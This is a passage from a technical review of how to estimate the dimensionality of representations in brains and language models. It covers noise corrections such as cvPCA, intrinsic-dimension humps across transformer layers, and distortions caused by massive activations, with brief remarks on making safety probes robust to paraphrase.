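The experiment shows that the correction works on one model with ordinary sentences. The researchers analysed each language separately, so their average describes how sentences vary within a language and leaves out differences between languages. Pooling all nine languages into one matrix would include those differences and could give a different dimension.

### When the prompts are the wrong ones

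The corrected estimate still applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If a researcher collects 483 sentences for testing translation, the correction estimates the dimension for an unlimited supply of similar sentences. The dimension for long conversations or adversarial prompts could be quite different.

The correction also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Suppose the researcher with 48 prompts adds a reworded version of each, making 96, and both wordings produce nearly the same activation. The correction removes the pairs that match a prompt with itself, but not those that match it with its reworded version. If the true value is 100, the corrected estimate is about 49. The researcher might easily trust that estimate because the matrix has 96 rows.

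Weights can help if the sample includes the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions. Chun and colleagues weight each stimulus by the share its type should have, divided by the share that type has in the sample. If a sample has 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts but the two kinds should count equally, each harmless prompt gets a weight of 0.56 and each harmful one a weight of 5. The result depends heavily on those 100 harmful prompts. The same method can adjust for a recording that contains too many neurons with a particular preference, such as for lines at one angle.

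Weighting the prompts can't make up for kinds of prompts that are missing. If every harmful prompt is a short, direct request in English, as in the narrow prompt sets of some refusal studies, no weighting will show how the model represents the same request in Kazakh or inside a story.

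## What does noise do to the estimate, and what is noise in a language model?

When a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, neuroscientists usually call the variation noise. This noise can raise or lower an estimate of dimension, depending on whether the neurons share it.

Take 100 neurons whose responses to a set of pictures vary equally along ten directions. Ten eigenvalues are 10 and the rest are zero, so the total variance is 100, or 1 per neuron, and the participation ratio is 10. Now add noise that also has a variance of 1 in every neuron. If each neuron's noise is independent, the covariance matrix gains 1 at every position on its diagonal and nothing elsewhere, which adds 1 to every eigenvalue. If all the neurons instead rise and fall together, the noise adds a single large eigenvalue of 100. (The table assumes that this shared direction is perpendicular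 to the other ten.)

| Noise | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | ten of 10 | 10 |
| Independent | ten of 11, ninety of 1 | 30.8 |
| Shared by all neurons | one of 100, ten of 10 | 3.6 |

Both kinds of noise double the total variance, but shared noise cuts the estimate by almost two thirds, while the other kind triples it. A weaker shared fluctuation, with an eigenvalue of 10, would instead raise the estimate by counting as an eleventh dimension.

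The usual remedy is to average over repeated showings, but it works slowly. With independent noise, averaging two repeats lowers the estimate from 30.8 to 20, and averaging ten lowers it to 11.9.

*Dealing with noisy data*, a university tutorial from Bonner Lab, shows that even a matrix of random numbers has a structured spectrum. For 100 independent neurons with a variance of 1 and 200 stimuli, random-matrix theory predicts estimated eigenvalues from about 0.09 to 2.9, even though every true eigenvalue is 1. Researchers therefore can't just look for the point where the spectrum becomes flat and call everything after it noise.

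### Measuring only what repeats

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, introduced a method that needs only two repeats. Cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) works like this:

1. Show every image twice, and make one activation matrix from the first showings and another from the second.
2. Find the principal components of the first matrix.
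3. Give each image two scores on each component, one from each matrix.
4. Multiply each image's two scores and average the products over all images. The result estimates the variance of the signal along that component.

Ordinary PCA squares the scores from one matrix, which also squares their noise. Multiplying each image's scores from two repeats avoids this, because noise that is positive on the first repeat is equally likely to be positive or negative on the second. Here are the scores of four images on one component, with noise chosen to cancel exactly.

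| Image | True signal | First showing | Second showing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −3 | 2 | −6 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −4 | 4 |

The signal has a variance of 5. Estimating it from the first showing alone would give 9, and from the second alone 10, while the products average exactly 5. With real data the noise cancels only approximately, which is one reason to use thousands of images.

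Stringer and colleagues applied cvPCA to seven recordings from the primary visual cortex of awake mice, each with about 10,000 neurons and about 2,800 natural images shown twice. They found that the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had a tenth of the variance of the first. This relationship is a power law with an exponent of 1, where the exponent is the power of n in the denominator. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural responses still followed a power law after the researchers removed that structure from the images.

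They interpreted the exponent as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. A slowly falling spectrum spreads information over many dimensions, which is efficient. But if it falls too slowly, the code is no longer smooth, and two nearly identical images can produce very different activity. They argued that an exponent of about 1 is the slowest fall that avoids this.

### A bend in the power law

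The cancellation in cvPCA removes noise from the variances but not from the directions. The components come from a matrix that contains both signal and noise, so strong noise can tilt them away from the directions in which the signal varies most.

Suppose the signal varies along a single direction, with a variance of 4, and very strong noise varies along a direction 45 degrees from it. The first principal component then points along the noise. Half the signal's variance falls along that component and half along the next, so cvPCA gives eigenvalues of 2 and 2 when the true ones are 4 and 0. More images wouldn't help, because the noise would still determine the components' directions.

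Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that this bias matters for the mouse recordings. They simulated data that resembled the recordings but followed a power law with a chosen exponent. cvPCA consistently underestimated the exponent, and the error was larger when the signal and the noise had unrelated directions. The same bias could affect *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, which used cvPCA on 166 macaque neurons and also found an exponent close to 1.

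Pospisil and Pillow's own estimator recovers the spectrum without finding directions. It first estimates the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue, the average cubed eigenvalue and so on, using formulas that are not biased by noise or by a small number of images. It then searches for a spectrum with those averages. In the simulations it recovered the correct exponent.

No single power law fitted the real recordings. A broken power law fitted much better, with an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The spectrum had this shape in all seven recordings, falling more slowly at first than Stringer and colleagues had reported and then faster. No part of it followed the 1/n law that their theory had seemed to explain.

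Whether this makes the code higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. Compared with a 1/n law, the participation ratio was 1.68 times higher on average, yet the number of components needed for 75% of the variance fell from 902 to 357. The participation ratio rose because the largest components became more equal. With 10,000 components, the first accounts for about 10% of the variance under a 1/n law and about 6% under the broken law with these rounded exponents. The number of components needed for 75% of the variance fell because the later components shrink faster. The preprint called the dimensionality "much higher than previously thought", based on the participation ratio. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional.

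The exact shape of the spectrum is still in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow had to choose the form of the curve before fitting it, and another form might fit as well. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, used a different cross-validated method and reported a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans.

### Correcting the participation ratio

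Estimating the participation ratio doesn't require estimating the whole spectrum. Chun and colleagues extended their small-sample correction to noisy data by using two repeats, an idea they took from Stringer and colleagues. The ratio's numerator depends on each neuron's variance, which they compute by multiplying the neuron's response on one repeat by its response on the other. Noise that is independent between repeats then averages out. The calculation doesn't use components, so it avoids the error that arises when noise tilts them.

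The correction doesn't remove noise that is correlated between repeats. If an animal gets drowsy and both showings of some pictures come late in the session, drowsiness affects both responses to those pictures, and its effect counts as signal. Chun and colleagues give slow drift and changes in overall responsiveness as examples of such noise.

Noise that neurons share within a repeat causes a further problem with the formula as written. To get the squared covariance of each pair of neurons for the denominator, the formula multiplies the covariance from the first repeat by the covariance from the second. A fluctuation common to both neurons contributes to both covariances, so it doesn't cancel. For the 100 neurons with shared noise, the numerator would correctly be 100², or 10,000, but the denominator would be 11,000 instead of 1,000. The estimate would be about 0.9, which is below the participation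 ratio's minimum of 1. Computing each covariance from one neuron's first repeat and the other neuron's second repeat would avoid this.

### Why noise misleads TwoNN

Noise is an even bigger problem for TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. Suppose that without noise, those neighbours are 2 and 3 units away. The ratio of the distances is 1.5, which on its own gives an estimate of about 2.5 dimensions. Independent noise in hundreds of neurons pushes any two points apart by roughly the same amount, say 10 units, almost at right angles to the true difference between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distances become 10.2 and 10.4. Their ratio falls to about 1.02, which gives an estimate of about 43 dimensions.

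Chun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension. Each simulated neuron's response was a sine wave of a random combination of the underlying variables, so the data lay on a curved surface. The responses ranged from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3. TwoNN strongly overestimated the dimension.

They also tried a local version of the participation ratio, similar to Recanatesi and colleagues' scale-dependent measure. Without corrections, it underestimated the dimension in small neighbourhoods because they contained so few points. With corrections for noise and sample size, it approached the true dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank to the minimum of four points.

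On recordings from monkey visual cortex, the corrected local estimate was again much lower than TwoNN's. Nobody knows the true dimension of these recordings, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from the artificial data.

### Noise that turned out to be movement

All these corrections treat whatever fails to repeat as noise, but some of that variation has an identifiable cause. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* reports that 47% of the neurons recorded in mouse visual cortex were significantly co-active with fidgets, small startle-like movements that the mice made while watching a screen. To an experimenter who hadn't filmed the mice, this activity would look like unexplained variation between repeats.

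Movement can also be mistaken for signal. Sounds evoke activity in the visual cortex of mice, but this activity may reflect movement rather than an encoding of sound. *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex* reports that the sounds also made the mice move, and that the time courses of the movement and the neural activity had a correlation of 0.75, with the movement coming about 28 milliseconds earlier. Even with no sound playing, activity along the main "sound" direction correlated with movement. Because a given sound tends to evoke similar movements each time, a method that keeps whatever repeats would keep the movement-related activity and count it as a response to the sound.

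The size of the effect may depend on the species. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, found that it was small in macaques. So calling variation "noise" is a hypothesis about its cause that may be true of one species but not another.

### What counts as a repeat for a language model

A language model's activations for a given prompt barely change from run to run. If we ran each prompt twice and used the two runs as repeats, cvPCA would therefore give the same result as ordinary PCA. Including both runs would distort the TwoNN estimate, because each activation's nearest neighbour could be the same prompt's activation from the other run, and the estimate would then reflect rounding errors.

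To separate signal from noise, researchers therefore have to change something between repeats, and their choice determines what the estimate means.

| What changes between repeats | Question the estimate answers |
|---|---|
| Wording (paraphrases) | How many dimensions carry the content of a request, however the user phrases it? |
| Prompt template | How many survive a change of format or instructions? |
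| Irrelevant context | How many survive when unrelated text comes before the request? |
| Sampled continuation | How much of the model's state during a reply does the prompt determine? |
| Training seed | Which geometry would appear again if developers retrained the model? |

The same layer of a model can have very different corrected participation ratios, all of them correct, depending on what changes between repeats. Suppose the content of requests varies along ten directions, each with a variance of 4, and their wording varies along forty others, each with a variance of 1. If the repeats are paraphrases, the variance from wording cancels out and the corrected ratio is 10. If the repeats keep the wording and change only the irrelevant context, the wording counts as signal and the ratio is 32.

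Paraphrases are the natural choice for a safety monitor, because users can phrase a harmful request in many ways. But a paraphrase may change more than wording. If the model answers a polite version of a request and refuses a blunt one, politeness helps determine refusal, and treating it as noise would hide its effect. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's replies to the two versions. They should also check who wrote the paraphrases. If another model wrote them and always made requests about weapons more formal, the formality would repeat across paraphrases along with the topic, much like the movements that sounds evoked in mice.

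Translations could serve as repeats too. Chun and colleagues analysed each language separately in their Llama 3 experiment. If we treated the English and French versions of the sentences as two repeats, we would instead estimate how many dimensions carry what a sentence and its translation have in common.

A template affects every prompt, so its effects on different prompts aren't independent. It may shift all the last-token states in the same direction, especially if it changes the final token. Subtracting each template's mean removes this shift but leaves the template's effect on the differences between prompts, which is the part a probe would have to be robust to.

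A researcher who uses irrelevant context as noise has to assign it at random. If the same paragraph about gardening precedes a request in both repeats, the estimate counts the paragraph's effect as signal. The researcher also has to be right that the paragraph is irrelevant. A few lines of fiction before a request might lead the model to treat the request as part of a story.

Variation between sampled replies is the closest match to a neuron's variability, because the randomness occurs in normal use. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can diverge. But this randomness starts only after the model has processed the prompt, so it can't be used to measure noise in the state at the prompt's last token. Later in the reply, one run may be refusing while the other complies, and the average of their activations could be a state the model never enters.

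If a model is retrained with a new random seed, unit 500 in the new model has no particular relation to unit 500 in the old one, so researchers can't multiply the two models' activations unit by unit. They would first have to align the models, as *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) did with brain scans from different people. The study found that, after alignment, people largely shared the dimensions of activity in visual cortex. The alignment should use different prompts from the estimate, or the alignment itself could create some of the agreement.

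A simpler option is to compute the dimension separately for each seed and compare the results. *Less is More* (Ruppik et al., 2025) did this with a local version of TwoNN applied to the activations of individual tokens. It averaged over five seeds for a tiny model that learned arithmetic from scratch, six for a model that tracks what a user wants in a dialogue, and four for an emotion classifier. The last two started from existing language models, so their seeds show only whether the result holds when the fine-tuning is repeated. Retraining a frontier model from scratch several times would be extremely expensive, and a developer would learn little from it about the particular model it was about to release.

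### Why Gaussian noise is a weak substitute for rewording

Ruppik and colleagues report that their estimates stayed stable under reasonable choices of sample size and neighbourhood size. Another simple robustness check is to add Gaussian noise (an independent random number for each unit) to the activations and estimate the dimension again. This tests how sensitive the estimator is to small errors, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a user rephrases a request, because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the effect of rewording may be concentrated in a few.

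In a layer of 4,096 units, Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 per unit typically moves an activation by a distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, but changes a probe's reading along any one direction by only about 1. If rewording the text moves the activation just as far but only within ten directions, and the probe reads one of those ten, its reading changes by about 20. A probe that passes a test with Gaussian noise could therefore easily fail when the text is paraphrased.

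Gaussian noise and rewording also affect the measured dimension differently. Gaussian noise adds variance in every direction, so it tends to raise the estimate. Rewording can raise or lower it, as shared noise does in neurons. Gaussian noise can also produce activations that no prompt would produce, and the model's response to those may not matter for its safety.

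## Why does estimated dimension rise and fall across a language model's layers?

Each layer of a language model produces its own activation matrix for the same prompts, so researchers can plot estimated dimension against depth. The curve usually rises over the early layers, peaks before or around the middle, and falls. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found this hump in six small models, using the states at every token. The estimates peaked at 19 to 22 with TwoNN and at 23 to 30 with the maximum-likelihood estimator, although the residual streams had between 768 and 2,048 units. The residual stream has the same width at every layer of a model, so its width can't explain the hump.

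Researchers agree much more about the rise and fall itself than about how to interpret it. The best-known interpretation is that estimated dimension peaks in the layers where the model extracts a text's meaning. A recent objection is that the estimates don't measure dimension at all.

### From proteins to language

Ansuini and colleagues described a similar hump in image-recognition networks in 2019. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues looked for it in transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They studied models trained on protein sequences and on images, averaged the activations over all positions in a sequence, and estimated the dimension with TwoNN.

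In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again towards the output. In three image models, it peaked at 25, 28 and 32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to 22 at about 40% of the depth before reaching a second, shallower peak.

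Valeriani and colleagues found that semantic information was clearest in the layers after the peak, where estimated dimension is low. In those layers, distant evolutionary relatives made up about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 40% in the last layer. In the image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40% of the way through the layers. They concluded that these models first expand the data, then compress it into an abstract summary, and finally decode the summary to produce an output.

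The paper's only result for a large language model was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, estimated dimension had three peaks and two low points across the layers, and sentences with neighbouring activations shared the same sentiment most often at the first low point.

### The abstraction phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, gave the peak the opposite role. They studied five models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 units: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, divided them into batches of 10,000, and took the last-token states. They estimated dimension with GRIDE at a neighbourhood size where the estimate was stable, usually comparing the distances to each point's 32nd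 and 64th nearest neighbours.

The estimated dimensions were in the tens. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the final layers, which was smaller than the first in all but OLMo.

Several results link the main peak to language processing. The estimate stayed low in every layer when the words of the text were shuffled. Across published snapshots of Pythia's training, the peak grew as training went on. Probes trained on layers around the peak were worse at reading surface properties, such as sentence length, but reached their best accuracy, or close to it, on tasks that need grammar or meaning, such as detecting two swapped words. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off there. Texts that were close neighbours at one model's peak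 tended to be close neighbours at another's.

OPT is the most informative comparison because its peak in estimated dimension and its probes' best accuracy both came about ten layers later than in the other models. In those other models, the peak and the improvement in the probes might coincide just because both happen at a certain depth. The shift in OPT is good evidence that the two go together, though it comes from one model.

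The shuffled-text result is also fairly strong, although Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text. The sizes differed in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, but the size for shuffled text was larger in six of these and smaller in the other six. Halving or doubling the size also changed the estimates for ordinary text very little. The difference in sizes is therefore unlikely to explain a drop that appeared in every model.

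The link to model quality is weaker. Models whose peak began earlier predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. The correlation between the height of the peak and the prediction error was −0.46, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 points from only five models.

Valeriani and colleagues found semantic information after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak. Cheng and colleagues point to differences in method. They used last-token states and trained classifiers, whereas the earlier study averaged over positions and relied on nearest neighbours. The results are also partly compatible, because the classifiers' accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak. A classifier can detect a property at the peak even if that property only determines which texts are neighbours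 in later layers.

Other work supports a connection between the profile and language but doesn't show what causes what. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found that a layer's estimated dimension corresponded closely to how well the layer predicted brain responses to language. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied three estimators to 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. It measured the residual stream separately from the updates that each layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes one token at a time) adds to it. Estimated dimension showed a clear hump across layers in the updates but changed more smoothly in the residual stream.

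Joshi and colleagues also read an answer from each layer by applying the model's final output step to it. On science and mathematics questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They describe this only as a correlation. A causal test would limit the dimension of the peak layers and check whether language processing suffers. Cheng and colleagues left that test to future work.

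### Can a layer raise the dimension at all?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising half of the hump can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum-likelihood estimator are designed to approach with unlimited data. The pointwise dimension at an activation is d if the probability that another activation falls within a distance r of it shrinks like r^d as r approaches zero. Formally, it is the limit of the logarithm of that probability divided by the logarithm of r.

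The other ingredient is a limit on stretching. A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that it never multiplies the distance between two points by more than L. Matrix multiplications, the usual activation functions and normalisation all have this property. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, has it as long as its inputs are bounded. The proof then takes three steps:

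1. Every point within r of an activation before the layer is within Lr of it afterwards.
2. The ball of radius Lr after the layer therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r did before.
3. If the earlier probability shrank like r², the later one can't shrink any faster than that. The factor L is constant, so it makes no difference in the limit, and the dimension after the layer is at most 2.

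A stack of such layers can preserve or lower the pointwise dimension, but can't raise it. Yet Schulte and Rügamer saw the usual early rise when they applied GRIDE to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms. A bias that was the same at every layer couldn't explain the rise, because it wouldn't change whether the estimates go up or down between layers.

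They also make a more radical argument about language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts and the activations they produce could in principle be listed one by one. Each activation has a positive probability. However small r becomes, the probability of landing within r of that activation never falls below this value, so the pointwise dimension is zero. On this argument, the true intrinsic dimension of every layer is zero.

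### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that each layer's activations depend only on the same activations one layer earlier. This holds for an image network if we take the whole output of each layer, but not for last-token states, because attention adds information from all earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence in their section on language models but still apply the theorem to the last-token state alone.

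The dimension of the last-token state can actually rise across a layer. Suppose every prompt ends with the same token, and the state of an earlier token varies over a flat disc. Before the layer, the last-token state is the same for every prompt, so its dimension is zero. The layer then copies the earlier token's state into the last one, so the last-token state now varies over a disc and has dimension two. The layer has not increased any distance between whole prompts by more than a fixed factor. The theorem holds for the states at all positions joined into one long vector, whose dimension is two both before and after the layer.

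Something similar happens with real text. In most current models, the last-token state before the first layer depends only on that token, so all prompts that end in "the" start at the same point. Their states separate only as the layers add information from earlier tokens. Averaging over positions, as Valeriani and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because two sequences can have the same average at one layer and different averages at the next.

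Even where the theorem applies, it concerns a limit that no estimate reaches. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.00001 wide, neighbours are so much farther apart along the strip than across it that TwoNN gives a dimension of 1. A layer that stretches the width 100,000 times turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to 2, although the pointwise dimension was 2 all along. The higher estimate still reflects a real change, because variation across the strip was once too small to matter and now affects which points are neighbours.

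The argument for dimension zero also misses what researchers meant to measure. Spike counts are whole numbers, so the possible responses of a group of neurons could be listed one by one too, and their pointwise dimension would also be zero. Nobody takes this as a reason to reject the two-dimensional torus in grid cells. Cheng and colleagues state that intrinsic dimension depends on scale in almost every real system, and they chose their neighbourhood sizes accordingly. (If the dimension really were zero at every layer, the theorem about rising dimension would also have nothing left to rule out.)

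The objection is partly right, because a layer can't create new independent facts about a prompt. If the estimate rises, the last token has taken in information from other positions, or the layer has enlarged differences that were already there. A peak of 30 doesn't mean that the model is computing 30 variables. The size of the estimate is also unreliable, because nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate high dimensions.

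### What the estimates respond to

Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what produces the hump, and their findings are useful even if one doubts the theorem. They found that last-token states move apart over the layers. In the early layers, a state's distances to its near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the estimate, as independent noise does.

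They then looked for what made the distances grow. The average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed across layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. But the length of the activations grew in much the same pattern as the distances.

Growing length can't be the whole explanation, though, because doubling every activation would double all distances and leave their ratios unchanged. The estimate rises only if near neighbours separate proportionally more than distant ones. Schulte and Rügamer found evidence of this in the spectral entropy of the centred states, which rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. They suggest that the hump reflects a change in how widely variance is spread over linear directions.

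This reading is more modest than "abstraction phase", but the two are compatible. A model that combines the words of a sentence into a meaning might well spread its last-token states over more directions. The profile of estimated dimension across layers would then reflect that processing, though its values would not be counts of anything.

### Nouns and prepositions

The choice of text can change the estimate as much as the choice of layer. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut Wikipedia passages off at a chosen word and recorded the state at that word in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers. They compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, and the nouns had a clearly higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that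 nouns have richer meanings.

But the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition passages in only about 43. When the researchers used 25 different words for each class, with 400 passages per word, the preposition passages had the higher dimension instead.

The reversal comes from how GRIDE chooses neighbours. Passages that end in the same word usually have similar states, so each word forms a cluster. Suppose there are N passages and n different final words, each equally common. Every word then has m = N/n passages, and each passage has m − 1 others in its cluster. Osman and colleagues use k for the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so k = 128 means the 64th and the 128th. The farther neighbour has to come from a different word once k is at least m, which happens when the number of words reaches

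n = N/k

With 10,000 passages and k = 128, that is about 78 words. The nearer neighbour leaves the cluster at twice that number.

| Different final words | Passages per word | Where the 64th and 128th neighbours come from | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 78 | More than 128 | Both from the same word | How one word's state varies with context |
| 78 to 156 | 64 to 128 | The nearer can be from the same word, the farther can't | A mixture |
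| More than 156 | Fewer than 64 | Both from other words | How different words are spread out |

In the original comparison, each noun had fewer than four passages on average, and each preposition had more than 200. The noun estimate therefore described the spread of the whole noun vocabulary, while the preposition estimate mostly described how single prepositions vary with context. The matched comparison put both classes in the top row of the table. It shows only that preposition states vary along more dimensions from one context to another than noun states do, at this scale, not that prepositions are more complex in general.

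Osman and colleagues tested the formula with eleven sets of 10,000 noun passages, ranging from a single repeated noun to 10,000 different ones, and six values of k from 16 to 512. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values nearly coincided and changed course at k/m = 1, as predicted. This test is demanding because the formula has no adjustable numbers. The formula also held for the maximum-likelihood estimator, for a mixture of word classes, and for seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

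Below the transition, using fewer different words gave a higher estimate, probably because each cluster then had more passages and showed more of its internal variation. Adding words had the opposite effect above the transition, where it raised the estimate until the estimate leveled off. At k = 512, the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical.

In early and middle layers, nearly all of a passage's closest neighbours ended in the same word as the passage itself. By the last layers, that share fell to between 20% and 40% in the most varied sets, still far above chance. As the clusters loosened, sets near the transition showed a sharp second peak in estimated dimension late in the network. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to neighbourhoods that begin to include passages ending in other words, rather than to a new stage of processing.

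The middle peak appeared on both sides of the transition, so the number of final words doesn't explain it. That number also doesn't explain why shuffled text gave low estimates in the study by Cheng and colleagues, because shuffling keeps every word's overall frequency. Their data probably mix both kinds of neighbourhood, though. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, about 500 of 10,000 sequences end in it, and the 64 nearest neighbours of each may all end in "the" too. If a word ends only three sequences, most of their neighbours must end in other words. The small late peak in their models might come from the same loosening of clusters, but nobody has tested this.

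### Comparing two sets of prompts

The same problem can arise in safety research. Chat models usually receive prompts in a fixed format that ends with the same tokens. This prevents last-token states from clustering by final word, but they can still cluster by topic, template or source.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates, and 1,000 harmless prompts written by real users. With k = 32, the transition is at 1,000/32, or about 31 templates, so the harmful set is below it. If prompts from the same template cluster together, the estimate for the harmful set describes variation within a template. The estimate for the harmless set describes how widely real requests differ. The two estimates would probably differ even if the model had no representation of harm.

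Matched sets have the same number of groups and the same number of prompts per group. Using the same k isn't enough, because the transition depends on k relative to group size. Osman and colleagues' formula can't give the transition point in advance for unlabelled groups, such as informal topics, but researchers can still inspect a sample of each prompt's nearest neighbours to see what they have in common.

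### When a few activations dominate

Some studies find a dip in the middle layers instead of a hump. *In Machina N400* (2025) measured the participation ratio in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on sentences with and without a word that made no sense. The ratio had a low point around layer 12 of 32. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that spectral entropy also drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers.

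Entropy drops mainly because a few units take values far larger than the rest at certain tokens, especially the first one in a prompt. Researchers call these values massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) measures them by dividing the largest absolute value in a state by the median. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found that, in six models solving mathematics problems, the first token's activation became huge at the same layers where entropy fell.

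A single very large state can bring both the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank close to 1. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the states of all but the first have length 10 and are perpendicular to each other. Without centring, both measures are 99 for those 99 states. Now include the first token's state, which has length 1,000 and is perpendicular to the rest. Its squared length is 1,000,000, while the squared lengths of the other 99 add up to 9,900. The participation ratio falls to 1.02 and the entropy-based rank to 1.1, although the other 99 states haven't changed. Centring wouldn't help much, because only one of the 100 states is large.

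This probably explains why spectral entropy can have a dip in one study and a hump in another. The dip appears when the rows of the matrix are the states of all the tokens in a prompt, including the first. Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the mean and used only the last token's state from each prompt, so their matrix did not include the first token's state.

Massive activations can also distort estimates from last-token states, because they occur at punctuation and other delimiters too. Suppose 1,000 last-token states vary equally along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. If ten of the prompts end at a token whose state is shifted by 1,000 units in one further direction, that direction has a variance of 9,900. The participation ratio drops from 100 to 1.02. The TwoNN estimate would barely change, since the other 990 prompts keep the same nearest neighbours. The same layer can therefore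 have a participation ratio near 1 and a nearest-neighbour estimate in the tens.

If every prompt had the large activation, subtracting the mean would remove most of it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found, mainly in Qwen3-4B, that the state of a massive-activation token points in nearly the same direction whatever the input and keeps that direction through the later layers.

Models differ greatly in how large their activations become. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there. In Llama 3 8B and one of the OLMo models, the largest values grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40, and models of this type needed hundreds of components at every depth. The variance in Qwen's middle layers is anisotropic, meaning very unequal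 across directions, so the low count doesn't show that these layers represent only one or two things about a text.

Architecture also affects estimated dimension. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model whose layers differ in width. The model's feed-forward activations kept a participation ratio of about 1,000 in the middle layers, with activity spread more evenly than in a conventional model. Low values in the middle layers are therefore partly a result of the architecture, and language processing doesn't require them.

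Before interpreting a dip, it helps to recompute the spectrum without the first token and delimiters, and to check whether a few units hold most of the variance. If the dip disappears, it came from those tokens or units. They may well still have a function in the model, because massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention from later tokens.

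### Uses of the layer profile

The profile is most useful for choosing which layers to examine when there are no labels. Valeriani and colleagues proposed using the low point after the first peak, and tested this on searches for distantly related proteins. Using a layer from the low stretch instead of the last layer improved the search by about 6%, with no further training. For text, Cheng and colleagues' results suggest starting with the layers in the main peak, where probes for grammar and meaning first reach their best accuracy.

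Comparing estimated dimension across layers can also reveal how one model changes during training. If developers run the same prompts through successive training snapshots, with the same estimator and neighbourhood size, the vocabulary and sample size can't cause the differences. If the hump in estimated dimension moves to other layers or flattens, the change is worth investigating, although massive activations that grow during training could still distort a spectral measure.

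The dimension profile across layers is a poor guide to how good a model is. Joshi and colleagues found that a lower dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy in Llama models, but the relationship varied widely in strength between datasets and disappeared when they considered all the models that performed above the baseline.

Safety teams usually have labels, because they need examples of harmful and harmless prompts to train a probe. They can train a probe at every layer and compare the results on new prompts, which is a more direct test of which layer works best than the dimension profile.

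## How many dimensions do refusal and harmfulness occupy?

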